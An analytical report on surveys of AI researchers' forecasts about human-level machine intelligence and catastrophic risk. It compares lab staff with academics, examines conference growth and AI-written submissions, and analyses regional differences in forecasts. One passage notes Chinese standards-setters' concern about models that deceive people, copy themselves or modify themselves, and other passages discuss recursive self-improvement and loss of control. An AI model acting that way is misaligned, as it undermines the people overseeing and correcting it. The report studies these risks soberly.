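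Seven participants worked at frontier labs, which the study defined as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Four had left such labs, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked for nonprofits. Most of the lab researchers thought the path to automating AI research was clear and would need only steady improvement. The academics were more divided, and several expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Former lab staff had mixed views.

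Participants' views did not always follow their affiliation. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, while a lab researcher expected gradual change instead of a sudden leap. Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so at least four of the nine academics did.

Groups this small can differ by chance. Suppose six of the seven lab researchers and four of the nine academics had called the path clear. If affiliation made no difference, at least six of the ten people with that view would be lab researchers about 12% of the time. The interviews are better evidence of how people at the labs reason than of how many of them hold a view.

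The academics were also unusual, because Field and colleagues looked for people who had written about AI that does research or attended workshops on it, and most conference authors have done neither. One doctoral student told them that most AI researchers do not even think about the problem. Ordinary conference authors may therefore differ from lab staff more than these academics did.

The first author sorted the interviews into themes alone, so nobody measured whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way. The team used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to classify participants' positions for the charts by reading the anonymized transcripts one at a time. Field and colleagues say they make no claims about any consensus among AI researchers.

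### One company's staff

Anthropic has since surveyed far more people, though only its own employees. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the employees' answers with those of American adults.

| | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their own job by 2030 | over half | 5% of workers |
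| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 75% | 28%, among people with jobs |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

A Korean-language account of the study, Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes how Anthropic chose the two groups. The staff survey was an internal poll from August 9 to 12, 2026, which 1,334 people from all departments answered. The public survey ran from August 11 to 23, and its 10,980 respondents had signed up for an online panel run by the polling firm Morning Consult, which weighted their answers to match the adult population. The study says repeatedly that the staff's answers are not company forecasts.

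The staff figure includes answers from all departments at Anthropic, including people who sell products and process contracts, so it doesn't represent AI researchers alone. It doesn't show whether the company's researchers expect faster progress than its lawyers do, or whether staff at OpenAI or Google DeepMind would answer the same way.

The comparison with the public also does not show how far the staff differ from conference authors, who might have given an answer anywhere between 39% and 91%, or outside that range. Measuring that gap would require asking both groups the same question in the same month, because opinions change. When Morning Consult repeated the public survey in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%.

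The answer options also differed, since members of the public could answer "don't know" while staff could only skip a question. Depending on the question, between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know", and the study left those answers out of its percentages. If the share on the Nobel question was in that range, between 31% and 34% of all public respondents expected such a discovery. The difference in format may therefore have made the 52-point gap look smaller than it was.

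Some of the gap on work comes from differences between jobs. Most people at an AI company work at a computer, where current AI systems are strongest, while the public includes nurses, cooks and electricians. An Anthropic programmer and an electrician could agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still give very different figures for their own jobs. The Nobel question doesn't have this problem because all respondents answer about the same achievement.

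Some results suggest that the two groups reason alike. Park reports that they had similar views of what AI can already do and differed mainly about the future. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found this link about equally strong in each. The staff therefore seem to share the other group's view of how AI affects the economy, but they expect AI to improve faster and report saving more time with it now.

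### Why an open letter is not a survey

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 appeal to the US government for ways to pace AI development, warns of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. Its website lists 1,171 signatories, while Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, put the number above 1,200 on July 29.

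Unlike a survey, the statement does not show how many people were asked or how many disagreed, so the share who supported it is unknown. If 5,000 people had seen it and could have signed, 23% did, but if 20,000 had, 6% did. An employee who did not sign may have opposed the text, never seen it, or preferred not to take a public position on government policy.

A signature also doesn't show exactly what a person believes, because everyone signed the same text. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signers, told Fortune that they did not want a pause. One signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, described the world as "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helps establish common knowledge that companies and countries may need to coordinate. A survey could have separated these views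 by asking, for example, how likely a loss of control is and whether companies should slow down now.

Employees could also see who else had signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Their names may have reassured employees who already agreed or pressured those who were unsure, and an anonymous survey avoids both effects.

The signatories are not all frontier-lab researchers either. The website calls them "employees of frontier AI companies", but they include staff of Thinking Machines and a company called Inherent, which would not count as frontier labs under Field and colleagues' definition. Some signatories are executives or policy staff.

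Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Fortune that the statement showed "strong consensus" among the companies' staff. The number of signatures cannot show consensus, but it does give a minimum for how many people in the industry share the concern, since more than a thousand of them signed the warning. This is evidence against the claim that only outsiders worry about losing control of AI.

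### What happens if all of them join the average

Suppose the frontier labs employ 2,000 researchers, none of whom is on a conference list of 20,000, and all of them are certain that HLMI will exist by 2040. Even in this extreme case, adding them to the survey would hardly change ESPAI's headline forecast.

The 2023 aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If 2,000 lab researchers who all gave it a 100% chance were added to the 20,000 conference authors, the combined average would reach 50% when the conference authors' average reached 45% (20,000 × 0.45 + 2,000 × 1 = 11,000, which is half of 22,000). If the conference authors' average rose by a steady two points a year, that would happen in 2044 or 2045. The 50% date would therefore move by two or three years, whereas changing the form of the question in 2023 moved it by 17.

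Adding lab researchers would also have little effect on the estimate of danger. The mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 9% in 2023. If the lab researchers' mean were 25%, the combined mean would be (20 × 9 + 2 × 25) / 22, or about 10.5%. In practice the change would be even smaller, because lab researchers would probably reply less often than the others.

Lab researchers' opinions can matter even if including them barely changes the average. Suppose 50 of 1,000 valley residents say a dam will fail, and ten engineers who have inspected it all say the same. Adding the engineers to the poll raises the share from 5% to 6%, but a sensible resident would want to know what the engineers said. Whether lab researchers are like those engineers depends on what they have seen and whether they have reasons to misjudge it.

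### Inside knowledge and conflicts of interest

The best reason to listen to frontier-lab staff is that they can use models before anyone else and see results that their employers never publish. A former lab researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside remember how weak the models were two and four years earlier, and which arguments against further progress turned out to be wrong. Such memories are less reliable than a scored record of forecasts, because people remember their opponents' mistakes more easily than their own.

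Outsiders have much less evidence about recursive self-improvement. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (November 2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes what an ordinary user can learn about it. He asked an AI system to train a language model from scratch, and it did so after a single instruction. When he asked for improvements, it tried several, with some success. The resulting model was still poor, but Conitzer had only a customer's limited computing power and no access to the companies' newest models. He presumes that more capable systems inside the companies are doing similar work with far more resources.

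The gap between what insiders and outsiders know may also grow. Twenty of Field and colleagues' interviewees gave a clear opinion on whether companies would release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models for internal use, and only four expected a public release. If that half is right, academics will judge progress by products that fall further and further behind the best systems.

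Staff also experience changes in their own work that outsiders can only read about. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. That gives employees good reason to expect rapid change in programming, but it is a weaker basis for predicting when robots will be able to do surgery, which HLMI also requires.

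Money is the most obvious reason to doubt researchers at the leading AI companies. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion. Employees who hold shares gain if investors believe that AI will improve quickly. This can affect their survey answers even if they are honest, because people tend to believe what benefits them financially. Some interview participants made a similar point about the companies, which have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do because they depend on investors.

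The financial incentive is less clear for warnings about danger. A warning can make a product sound powerful, but it can also bring regulation that reduces the product's value. Conitzer finds skepticism natural when companies are about to sell shares at very high valuations, but he wonders whether any company would advertise how much damage its product could do. His impression is that many employees who raise concerns are sincere. So financial interest is a better reason to discount an early date for HLMI than to discount a high estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

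Selection affects both kinds of forecast. Lab participants told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the labs, the same process that may have made attendees of AGI conferences expect early dates. Anthropic may be an extreme case, since Nolan reports that the company built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity. Her headline also mentions effective altruists on its staff, who belong to a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and employees hoping to profit from selling shares. These groups could agree, for different reasons, about how soon powerful AI will arrive.

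People who join a lab then work with others who think as they do. Lab researchers said their leaders encourage discussion of recursive self-improvement, and participants generally reported that their colleagues shared their views. Academics described the opposite pressure. One professor said that in academia, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough," and another participant said people who raise such scenarios risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Conitzer attributes some of this caution to the "AI winters", when earlier researchers' failed promises gave the field a bad reputation.

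Shared habits of thought make a large poll less informative than its size suggests. If any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* answers is about as accurate as the average from

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent people. With a correlation of only 0.05, Anthropic's 1,334 employees would be worth about 20 independent judges, and 10,000 employees would still be worth only about 20. The same correlation would reduce the 2,778 respondents of the 2023 ESPAI to about 20 as well. But if the two groups' errors were unrelated to each other, giving each group's average equal weight would be worth about 40 judges. Even if lab researchers are no better at forecasting than conference authors, then, asking them can add more information than asking thousands more conference authors.

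## How have the authors at machine learning conferences changed since 2015?

The machine learning conference ICML accepted 270 papers in 2015 and 6,552 in 2026. A survey team that invited every ICML author in both years would have applied the same rule to a much larger research community the second time.

### Submissions and accepted papers

The 2015 figures below come from Wikiwand's copy of the Wikipedia article *International Conference on Machine Learning*. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from Paper Copilot's independent count, *ICML statistics*, and the 2026 figures are the official ones in ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

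| ICML | Submitted | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,037 | 270 | 26% |
| 2024 | 9,653 | 2,944 | 30% |
| 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 27% |
| 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 27% |

The other two large machine learning conferences have grown in much the same way. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). *Explaining the New Policies*, from the organizers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), gives rounded figures for ICLR of 12,000 submissions for the 2025 meeting, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027, for which authors submitted in autumn 2026. Hiemstra (2026) reposted a table with a slightly lower count for ICLR 2027, 55,972, which was still more than all the conference's earlier years combined.

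ICML has accepted roughly the same share of papers despite this growth. Acceptance therefore works more like a ranking than a fixed standard, because a paper has to be rated above about three-quarters of that year's other submissions. When submissions doubled between 2025 and 2026, acceptances doubled too. Either researchers wrote twice as many good papers or reviewers accepted weaker ones, and the totals are consistent with both.

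Attendance figures suggest that the 2026 jump in papers came partly from new authors. A little over 8,000 people attended ICML in 2025 and 22,789 in 2026, including those online, and in-person registration sold out for the first time. The extra attendees outnumbered the extra papers by about four to one. Many attendees are not authors, so this is only indirect evidence about who the authors are.

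### How much the survey lists grew

The ESPAI mailings give a rough count of people instead of papers. In 2016 the team wrote to 1,634 NeurIPS and ICML authors. In 2022 AI Impacts contacted about 4,271, a random half of the authors at the two conferences. A full mailing would have reached about 8,542, roughly 5.2 times as many as in 2016.

The two lists come from papers from 2015 and 2021, so 5.2-fold growth is about 32% a year. The estimate depends on what share of authors' email addresses the team found each time. If it found 75% in 2016 and 92% in 2022, the number of authors grew only about 4.3-fold.

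The 2023 survey used six venues and contacted 20,066 people. Of those who opened it, 58% had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2022. If the same was true of everyone contacted, about 11,600 came from these two original conferences, seven times as many as in 2016. Part of the increase since the 2022 survey may be due to a better search for addresses.

This growth limits how many people could have been on both lists. Even if all 1,634 of the people contacted in 2016 had published at the two conferences again in 2021, they would have made up only 19% of the later list. At least four in five people on it were therefore new since 2015, and the real share must be higher, because some of the 2015 authors had retired, changed fields or simply published nothing there that year. (How far this turnover accounts for changes in the forecasts is a separate question.)

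The typical newcomer to the list had probably already worked in their main area of AI for two or three years. If the number of authors grows by 32% a year and nobody leaves, half of them will have arrived within the past 2.5 years, but the median respondent to the 2023 survey had spent five years in their main area. Newcomers could be doctoral students publishing a first paper midway through the degree, or established researchers who used to publish elsewhere.

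The lists also grow faster when papers have more co-authors. University College London's list of preprint authors had 3.8 different people per paper, and the average team was larger than that because people who wrote several papers counted only once. If each ICML paper in 2026 added three or four people, the conference alone would have had between 20,000 and 26,000 authors, about as many as the ESPAI team found at all six venues in 2022.

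### Country and employer

MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, published the best-known figures on where the authors come from. It traced the careers of authors from a sample of papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2019 and again in 2022. The share who earned their first degree in China rose from about three in ten to almost half. The share working in the United States fell from about 60% to just over 40%, and the share working in China rose from about one in ten to more than a quarter.

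Few people who studied outside China work there, so these figures suggest that a growing proportion of Chinese graduates were staying or returning. Lists of conference authors compiled by the same rule three years apart can therefore have quite different mixes of countries, which affects a survey's results if people in different countries give different answers.

The evidence on employers is weaker. Lodha (2025), in *ML Publication Trends*, used a language model to sort 12,887 differently worded affiliations from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR papers published between 2006 and 2024. Roughly 70% to 80% of the affiliations were academic and most of the others were companies. Google, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology appeared most often.

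Lodha's work was a student assignment, and its printed totals cannot be right, because they include 38,510 different papers but only 18,345 links between an author and an institution, although every paper has at least one author. The rough split between universities and companies is still plausible, but it pools nineteen years, so it does not show whether the company share rose or fell.

Lodha also counted affiliations, not people. If company researchers publish more papers per person than students do, they make up a smaller share of ESPAI's list than of Lodha's data.

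### Newcomers and new topics

According to the organizers of ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author on the program committee, which reviews papers and decides which to accept. This gives some idea of how many papers come from newcomers, because ICLR expects experienced authors to review other people's submissions in return for having their own reviewed. The organizers rejected a quarter of the submissions with no author on the committee without a full review, and reviewers accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers.

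These figures allow an estimate of how well reviewing filters out papers with no committee member among the authors. Out of every 100 submissions, 20 were such papers, and 15 of those reached full review. If reviewers accepted 15% of these 15 and 30% of the 80 other submissions, they accepted about 2 and 24. Papers without a committee member would then fall from 20% of submissions to about 9% of accepted papers. That share would be the same for any acceptance rates, as long as the rate for these papers was half the rate for the others.

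The filter works less well as the share of such submissions rises, and the organizers expected a much higher share for ICLR 2027. If it were 50%, the same rates would make these papers 27% of those accepted.

The number of papers with no author on the committee is only a rough guide to how many authors are beginners. It leaves out a paper by a professor on the committee and five first-time authors, but might include one by an established biologist submitting to ICLR for the first time. The organizers also found many excellent papers in this group.

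The share of students among authors has probably risen, but rapid growth alone does not establish this, because companies were also hiring and researchers from other fields were moving in.

Many more papers now deal with language models. This may be because new people have entered the sampling frame, or because people already in it have switched from other subfields, such as computer vision. The ESPAI team also changed the mix of subfields in 2023 by adding conferences that cover planning and logical reasoning.

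### Papers written by AI

Surveys that recruit published authors rely on the assumption that authors understand the research in their papers. That assumption is weaker now that people can use AI to produce a paper without doing the work or following the argument.

In 2026, NeurIPS required authors in its track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments, to write the text substantially themselves. The organizers checked submissions with Pangram, a program that estimates which passages an AI wrote. They rejected 178 papers (18.4%) and asked for proof that another 123 had followed the rule (NeurIPS, 2026).

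| Share of submissions | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Position papers with at least half of the text flagged | 28.5% | 70.5% |
| Position papers with at least 90% flagged | 11.9% | 42.7% |
| Dataset and evaluation papers with at least half flagged | 5.6% | 43.7% |
| Dataset and evaluation papers with at least 90% flagged | 0.8% | 9.3% |

The exact percentages depend on the program's settings. Pangram normally judges text in blocks of 250 to 350 words, and it can flag a block that is only partly AI-written. When the organizers used blocks of about 100 words, the share of 2026 position papers with at least 90% of their text flagged fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The rise between the two years is more reliable, because both columns use the same settings. Pangram flagged none of 159 papers from a 2022 conference held before ChatGPT's release, so it rarely flags human writing as AI-written.

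Flagged text does not show that an author lacks expertise, because a researcher can design and run an experiment, understand the results and leave the writing to a language model. *An analysis of AI generated content*, which applied the same program to submissions to a workshop on the inner workings of AI models, found more AI-like writing than average in single-author papers and in papers by people who were first author on several. These people may be using AI to produce many papers, but the program measures only writing style.

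In September 2026 an editor of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) invited authors to discuss ten submissions. TMLR reported that most could not answer basic or technical questions about their work. But the editor had chosen submissions that were already heading for rejection, so this is weak evidence about accepted papers.

*Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 and 10 arXiv preprints that contain placeholders or statements that their results are not real. In one submission, five tables carried the warning that "all values are simulated placeholder results". The authors had apparently not read their papers closely enough to remove such remarks. Shah cautions that the statements do not prove that AI was involved or that anyone meant to deceive. The 20 submissions are also a tiny share of about 56,000, though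 the count includes only papers whose text discloses the problem.

ICLR submissions must pass review before their authors join a conference list, whereas a list made from preprints would include authors immediately, without waiting for review.

Peer review does not catch everything either. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports a count by GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and checking citations. Reviewers who miss references to nonexistent papers may miss other signs that nobody checked the manuscript. However, a false reference is weak evidence about the rest of a paper, and GPTZero was using the count to promote its product.

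Most of this affects future surveys more than past ones. The 2016, 2022 and 2023 ESPAI lists all came from papers that appeared before AI systems could write a convincing paper. The NeurIPS organizers note that even among papers accepted for ICLR 2026, Pangram classified only 1% as AI-generated. A list made from papers published in 2026 or 2027 will be more affected.

### Good papers by people who do not understand them

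Reviewers have more trouble rejecting a good AI-written paper than a bad one, because they have no reason to reject a correct and important result. The organizers of the theory conference STOC write that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone studies them. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, likewise observes that work done almost entirely by AI, and as good as papers at major theory conferences, is becoming more common.

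Theory papers are an extreme case, because a reader can check a proof without knowing who found it. Many machine learning papers depend on experiments that someone has to choose. The ICLR organizers think current AI systems are poor at choosing research questions even when their work is correct, which would help reviewers spot papers that no person guided. Such papers will be harder to spot if the systems improve.

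STOC is therefore testing authors by requiring a video of 20 to 30 minutes with each submission to its 2027 meeting, in which at least one listed author explains the work on camera. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors may use AI to prepare the slides but must give the talk themselves. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and nobody may be an author on more than five.

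A recorded talk is better evidence of expertise than a name on a paper, but only for the person who speaks. If one of a paper's five authors records the talk, the other four could know very little and still be on a list made from the proceedings.

Submissions surged despite the new rules. STOC had about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and its organizers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without limits. STOC's public list has 1,665.

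Machine learning conferences have relied mainly on submission limits. ICLR 2027 allows each author at most 20 submissions, and only one of those can be a paper with no author qualified to review. CVPR, the main computer vision conference, has a limit of 25 and a similar one-paper rule for teams in which nobody has had a paper accepted at a listed venue. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes ICML's rules against splitting one idea across many papers and submitting low-quality AI text. The organizers can reject every paper by everyone involved in a violation.

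A limit on how many papers each person can submit may affect a survey's sample even if the survey counts each person once, because submitting more papers improves a person's chance of getting onto the list. Suppose reviewers accept 10% of weak papers, deciding each case independently. Someone who submits one such paper has a 10% chance of becoming a published author that year. With five papers the chance is 41%, and with 20 it is 88%. Reviewers' decisions on one person's papers are probably not fully independent, so the advantage of submitting many is smaller than these figures suggest.

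The one-paper rule should therefore protect the list more than the limit of 20 does. Fewer than 0.2% of ICLR authors submitted more than 20 papers in 2026, whereas about 40% of the submissions with no committee member among their authors came from people who submitted several such papers. But the rule also gives newcomers a reason to add an experienced researcher who did none of the work, and the ICLR organizers say they are watching for such "gift authorships". Anyone who accepted one would join the list for a paper that is no evidence of their expertise.

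Since 2026, ICML has not required authors whose papers are accepted to attend the conference, and those who stay away give no talk and present no poster. This helps people who cannot travel or get a visa, but it also makes it easier to become a published author without answering other researchers' questions about the work.

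## Do answers depend on country or conference?

Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expect HLMI much sooner than those who took it in North America. The ESPAI team found this gap in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and it is the largest difference between groups of respondents that the team has measured for HLMI dates. In 2023, the conference where respondents had published made almost no difference.

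### Thirty years or seventy-four

Grace and colleagues grouped the 2016 respondents by the region of their undergraduate university. In aggregate, respondents who had studied in Asia gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave it an even chance within 74 years. For the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States.

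Undergraduate university was a stand-in for country of origin, and many people in the Asian group had since moved abroad to study or work. A doctoral student at Stanford with a first degree from Beijing would count as Asian in this comparison.

The forecasts from people who had studied in Asia and North America probably rest on only about 80 and 65 people, since HLMI questions drew 259 responses in 2016 and about 30% and 25% of all respondents had studied in those regions. Chance is still unlikely to explain the difference between the two forecasts. After allowing for gender, citations, seniority and the form of the question, people who had studied in North America expected HLMI to take about 2.9 times as long as people who had studied in Asia did, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 4.3.

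Age is a poor explanation for the gap, because seniority did not predict HLMI dates in the same analysis. The European forecast fell between the other two, at 1.7 times the Asian figure. The forecast for the whole sample was 45 years. The North American forecast was 29 years later than that and the Asian forecast 15 years earlier, so the North Americans' late dates need explaining at least as much as the Asian group's early ones.

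The gap was much smaller for some specific jobs. The table shows how many years after 2016 each group thought there would be a 50% chance that machines could do the job better and more cheaply than people.

| | Asia | Europe | North America | North America ÷ Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 | 1.0 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 2.0 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 | 1.3 |
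| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 | 1.1 |
| All occupations (FAOL) | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 | 1.6 |

For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the ratio was 2.5. Only 97 people answered the question about full automation of labor (FAOL), so each column probably represents 25 to 30 people, and a difference of a few years between columns means little.

### Eleven years in 2023

Grace and colleagues found that in 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else did. This comparison is more reliable than the 2016 one because it includes 624 people from Asian universities and 985 from elsewhere.

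The 44-year gap in 2016 and the 11-year gap in 2023 are not directly comparable, because the first is between Asia and North America, the region with the latest dates, and the second is between Asia and all other regions. About a third of the 2016 respondents whose region is known had studied in Asia. If their forecast was 30 years and the overall forecast was 45, everyone else's must have been about 52, which makes the 2016 gap between Asia and all other regions about 22 years. In 2023 the overall forecast was 24 years, and an 11-year gap implies about 17 years for the Asian group and 28 for the rest. These estimates are rough because the 50% points of separate groups do not average exactly. They put the others' forecast at about 1.75 times the Asian group's in 2016 and about 1.65 times in 2023, so the gap narrowed in years as all the forecasts became shorter, but hardly changed in proportion.

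People in Asia also replied at only 84% of the overall rate. AI Impacts concludes that an unbiased survey would find AI "sooner and more risky". The direction is right, but the effect on HLMI dates is small. People who had studied in Asia made up 39% of the respondents in the regional comparison. If they replied at 84% of the overall rate, they were about 46% of the list, and weighting them to that share would bring the forecast forward by 0.07 × 11 years, or about 0.8 years. This may overstate the effect, because the published paper gives the 84% for "people in Asia", while AI Impacts applies it to everyone who studied there, including those who have since moved away.

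A change in the proportion of authors from Asian universities would shift the average in the same way, and that proportion has been rising.

### More hopeful and more worried

Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median probability of 10% to extinction or similar disempowerment, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America. But they were also the most hopeful group when asked to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of HLMI.

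| Median probability, 2023 | Asia | North America | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Extremely bad (such as human extinction) | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The last row conflicts with the doubled figure for extinction, because the two questions cover much the same event. This may be because people answering such questions favor round numbers. Suppose 52 out of 100 people answer 5% or less and the other 48 answer 10% or more, so the median is 5%. If three people move from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%, although the group's views have barely changed. The regional difference on extinction could therefore be slight, and the HLMI dates are better evidence of a real disagreement.

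Some critics suspect that people who know AI Impacts for its interest in extinction are more likely to take the survey, pushing up the survey's estimates of extinction risk. AI Impacts replies that such people are presumably more common among those who studied in the United States than in Asia. The Asian group's median estimate was at least as high as the American group's, so familiarity with AI Impacts is unlikely to explain the concern about extinction.

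### Optimism, wording and language

One explanation is that people in Asia are more optimistic about technology. The polling company Ipsos (2024) surveyed the public in 32 countries and found that Asia was the region most excited about a future with AI, while English-speaking countries were more cautious. The outcomes in the table above fit this pattern. But people can welcome a technology without expecting it soon, and general optimism about progress should have made all the Asian group's 2016 forecasts earlier. The Asian and North American groups gave almost the same date for machines to replace truck drivers, and Europeans expected machines to replace AI researchers sooner than the Asian group did.

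People can also be enthusiastic about AI products while fearing more powerful systems. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) compared how samples in China and Germany rated the risk in statements about AI. The Chinese sample saw little risk in AI as a conversation partner for elderly people (−33%) but considerable risk in AI surpassing human intelligence (+40%). Everyone in that sample gave misuse by criminals the highest possible rating, which suggests that only a few people rated each statement. The participants were not AI researchers, so their ratings are only a hint about why hope and worry might both be higher in the Asian group.

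Respondents may also have understood HLMI differently. The definition covers *every* task, but someone could easily take "high-level machine intelligence" to mean something less, such as a system as capable as a typical person at most things. If more people in the Asian group read it that way, their HLMI dates would be early, while their dates for particular jobs would be closer to everyone else's. The 2016 results fit this pattern, with the Asian group putting FAOL 3.5 times as far away as HLMI and the North American group putting it 2.3 times as far away. However, different people answered the two questions, and the FAOL groups were very small.

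A numerical definition leaves less room for such differences. The definition in the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. If the regional gap were much narrower on a question like that, wording would be a large part of the explanation.

Language might have made such misreadings more common, although everyone on the list had published conference papers in English. But language alone does not explain the order of the regions, because most Europeans also learn English as a second language, and in 2016 the European group gave later dates than the Asian group.

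To find out whether upbringing or present surroundings matter more, a survey team could compare people who studied in Asia and still work there with those who studied in Asia and moved to North America. If the second group's forecasts resembled those of their American colleagues, the local research community would be the more likely influence. Grouping respondents by undergraduate university combines the two groups.

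### Evidence from within China

In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, China's two leading universities. In *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024), they report that 80% agreed that AI will do more good than harm for society. This fits the hopeful answers of the Asian group in ESPAI. In the 2023 ESPAI, 68% of all respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, but the questions differ too much to compare the two percentages. The students also were not researchers, and their view of AI's benefits does not show when they expect human-level machines.

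Interviews with researchers suggest otherwise. In the study by Field and colleagues, participants who knew Chinese AI research communities described widespread skepticism there about an intelligence explosion. A professor from China said that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, think it is "years ahead", and that Chinese AI companies "just want to use AI to make some money". Several participants described similar skepticism in Germany and the United Kingdom, and a doctoral student contrasted it with the mindset of Silicon Valley.

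These accounts fit poorly with a group that expects HLMI 11 years before everyone else, but they do not directly contradict it. Someone can expect machines to improve steadily and match people by 2040, yet doubt that they would then improve themselves explosively. The professor was also describing people in China, including members of the public on social media, while ESPAI's Asian group includes graduates of universities across Asia, many of whom may live outside it. Field and colleagues call their international comparisons speculative.

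*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) describes an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars who are concerned about existential risk. It quotes a paper by Peking University scientists who argued that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic by default. The Chinese committee that writes cybersecurity standards has also called for caution about models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. These statements show that the idea of existential risk from AI is familiar in China, but not how many researchers there would give extinction a 10% chance.

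### Six venues compared

In 2023, Grace and colleagues added four venues to the original two, NeurIPS and ICML. To check whether this had changed the results, they compared answers from the two groups of authors on every forecast that the 2022 survey had also included.

| Forecast | Difference between the two groups' 50% dates |
|---|---|
| HLMI | 0.25 years |
| FAOL | 6.3 years |
| Beating professional testers at all Atari games | 4.5 years |
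| Telephone banking | 1.3 years |
| Each of the other 34 tasks and occupations | under 0.6 years |

Of the 38 differences in their table, 22 are positive and 16 are negative, but the table does not indicate which sign means that the original venues' authors gave earlier dates. If one group had generally given earlier dates than the other, the signs would probably have been less evenly split.

The six-year difference for FAOL is only about 7%, since the 2023 forecast put FAOL 93 years away. Only 774 people answered that question, and their answers varied enormously. The Atari result is odder because that task was expected much sooner. But each task drew only about 250 estimates, and among 38 comparisons one or two are likely to stand out by chance.

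Adding venues changed the HLMI forecast very little. People who had published only at the added venues were 42% of those who opened the survey, so a quarter-year difference between them and the rest would move the combined forecast by about a tenth of a year. If individual HLMI answers have a standard deviation of about 34 years, as a comparison of the 2022 and 2023 waves suggests, chance could shift the measured difference by about three years in either direction, so the true difference could be larger. Even a true difference of three and a half years would have moved the combined forecast by only a year and a half.

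Grace and colleagues describe the comparison in one place as between the original and added venues, and in another as between the original venues' authors and the full sample, which includes those authors. If the published differences come from the second comparison, the gap between the original and added venues would be about 2.4 times as large, or 0.6 years for HLMI and 15 years for FAOL. That would still be reassuring for HLMI, but less so for FAOL.

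The result also weakens another possible explanation for the regional gap, that people who studied in Asia work in different subfields from those who studied in North America. The added venues covered more AI specialties, but the HLMI forecast hardly changed. Subfield could still matter if differences between specialties canceled out within each group of venues.

The comparison of venues covers only dates, not the risk of extinction. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace and colleagues wrote that the two groups' opinions were very similar "where we checked", a claim limited to the questions they compared.

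All six venues also draw on one broad research community. About one in six people who opened the survey had published at both an original and an added venue in 2022, and others had probably done so in earlier years. A paper that NeurIPS rejects in September may well be submitted to ICLR the same month. Agreement between the original and added groups suggests that the choice among these venues matters little, but it doesn't show how people who publish only at robotics or AI ethics conferences, or who do not publish, would answer.

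Toby Walsh's 2017 survey is a partial test of whether experts outside machine learning answer differently. He asked about HLMI in almost the same words as ESPAI, and the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists. Grace and colleagues compared these dates with 2057 for their 2016 respondents and concluded that experts outside machine learning had similar views. The gap of four to eight years is small compared with the 44-year gap between Asia and North America.

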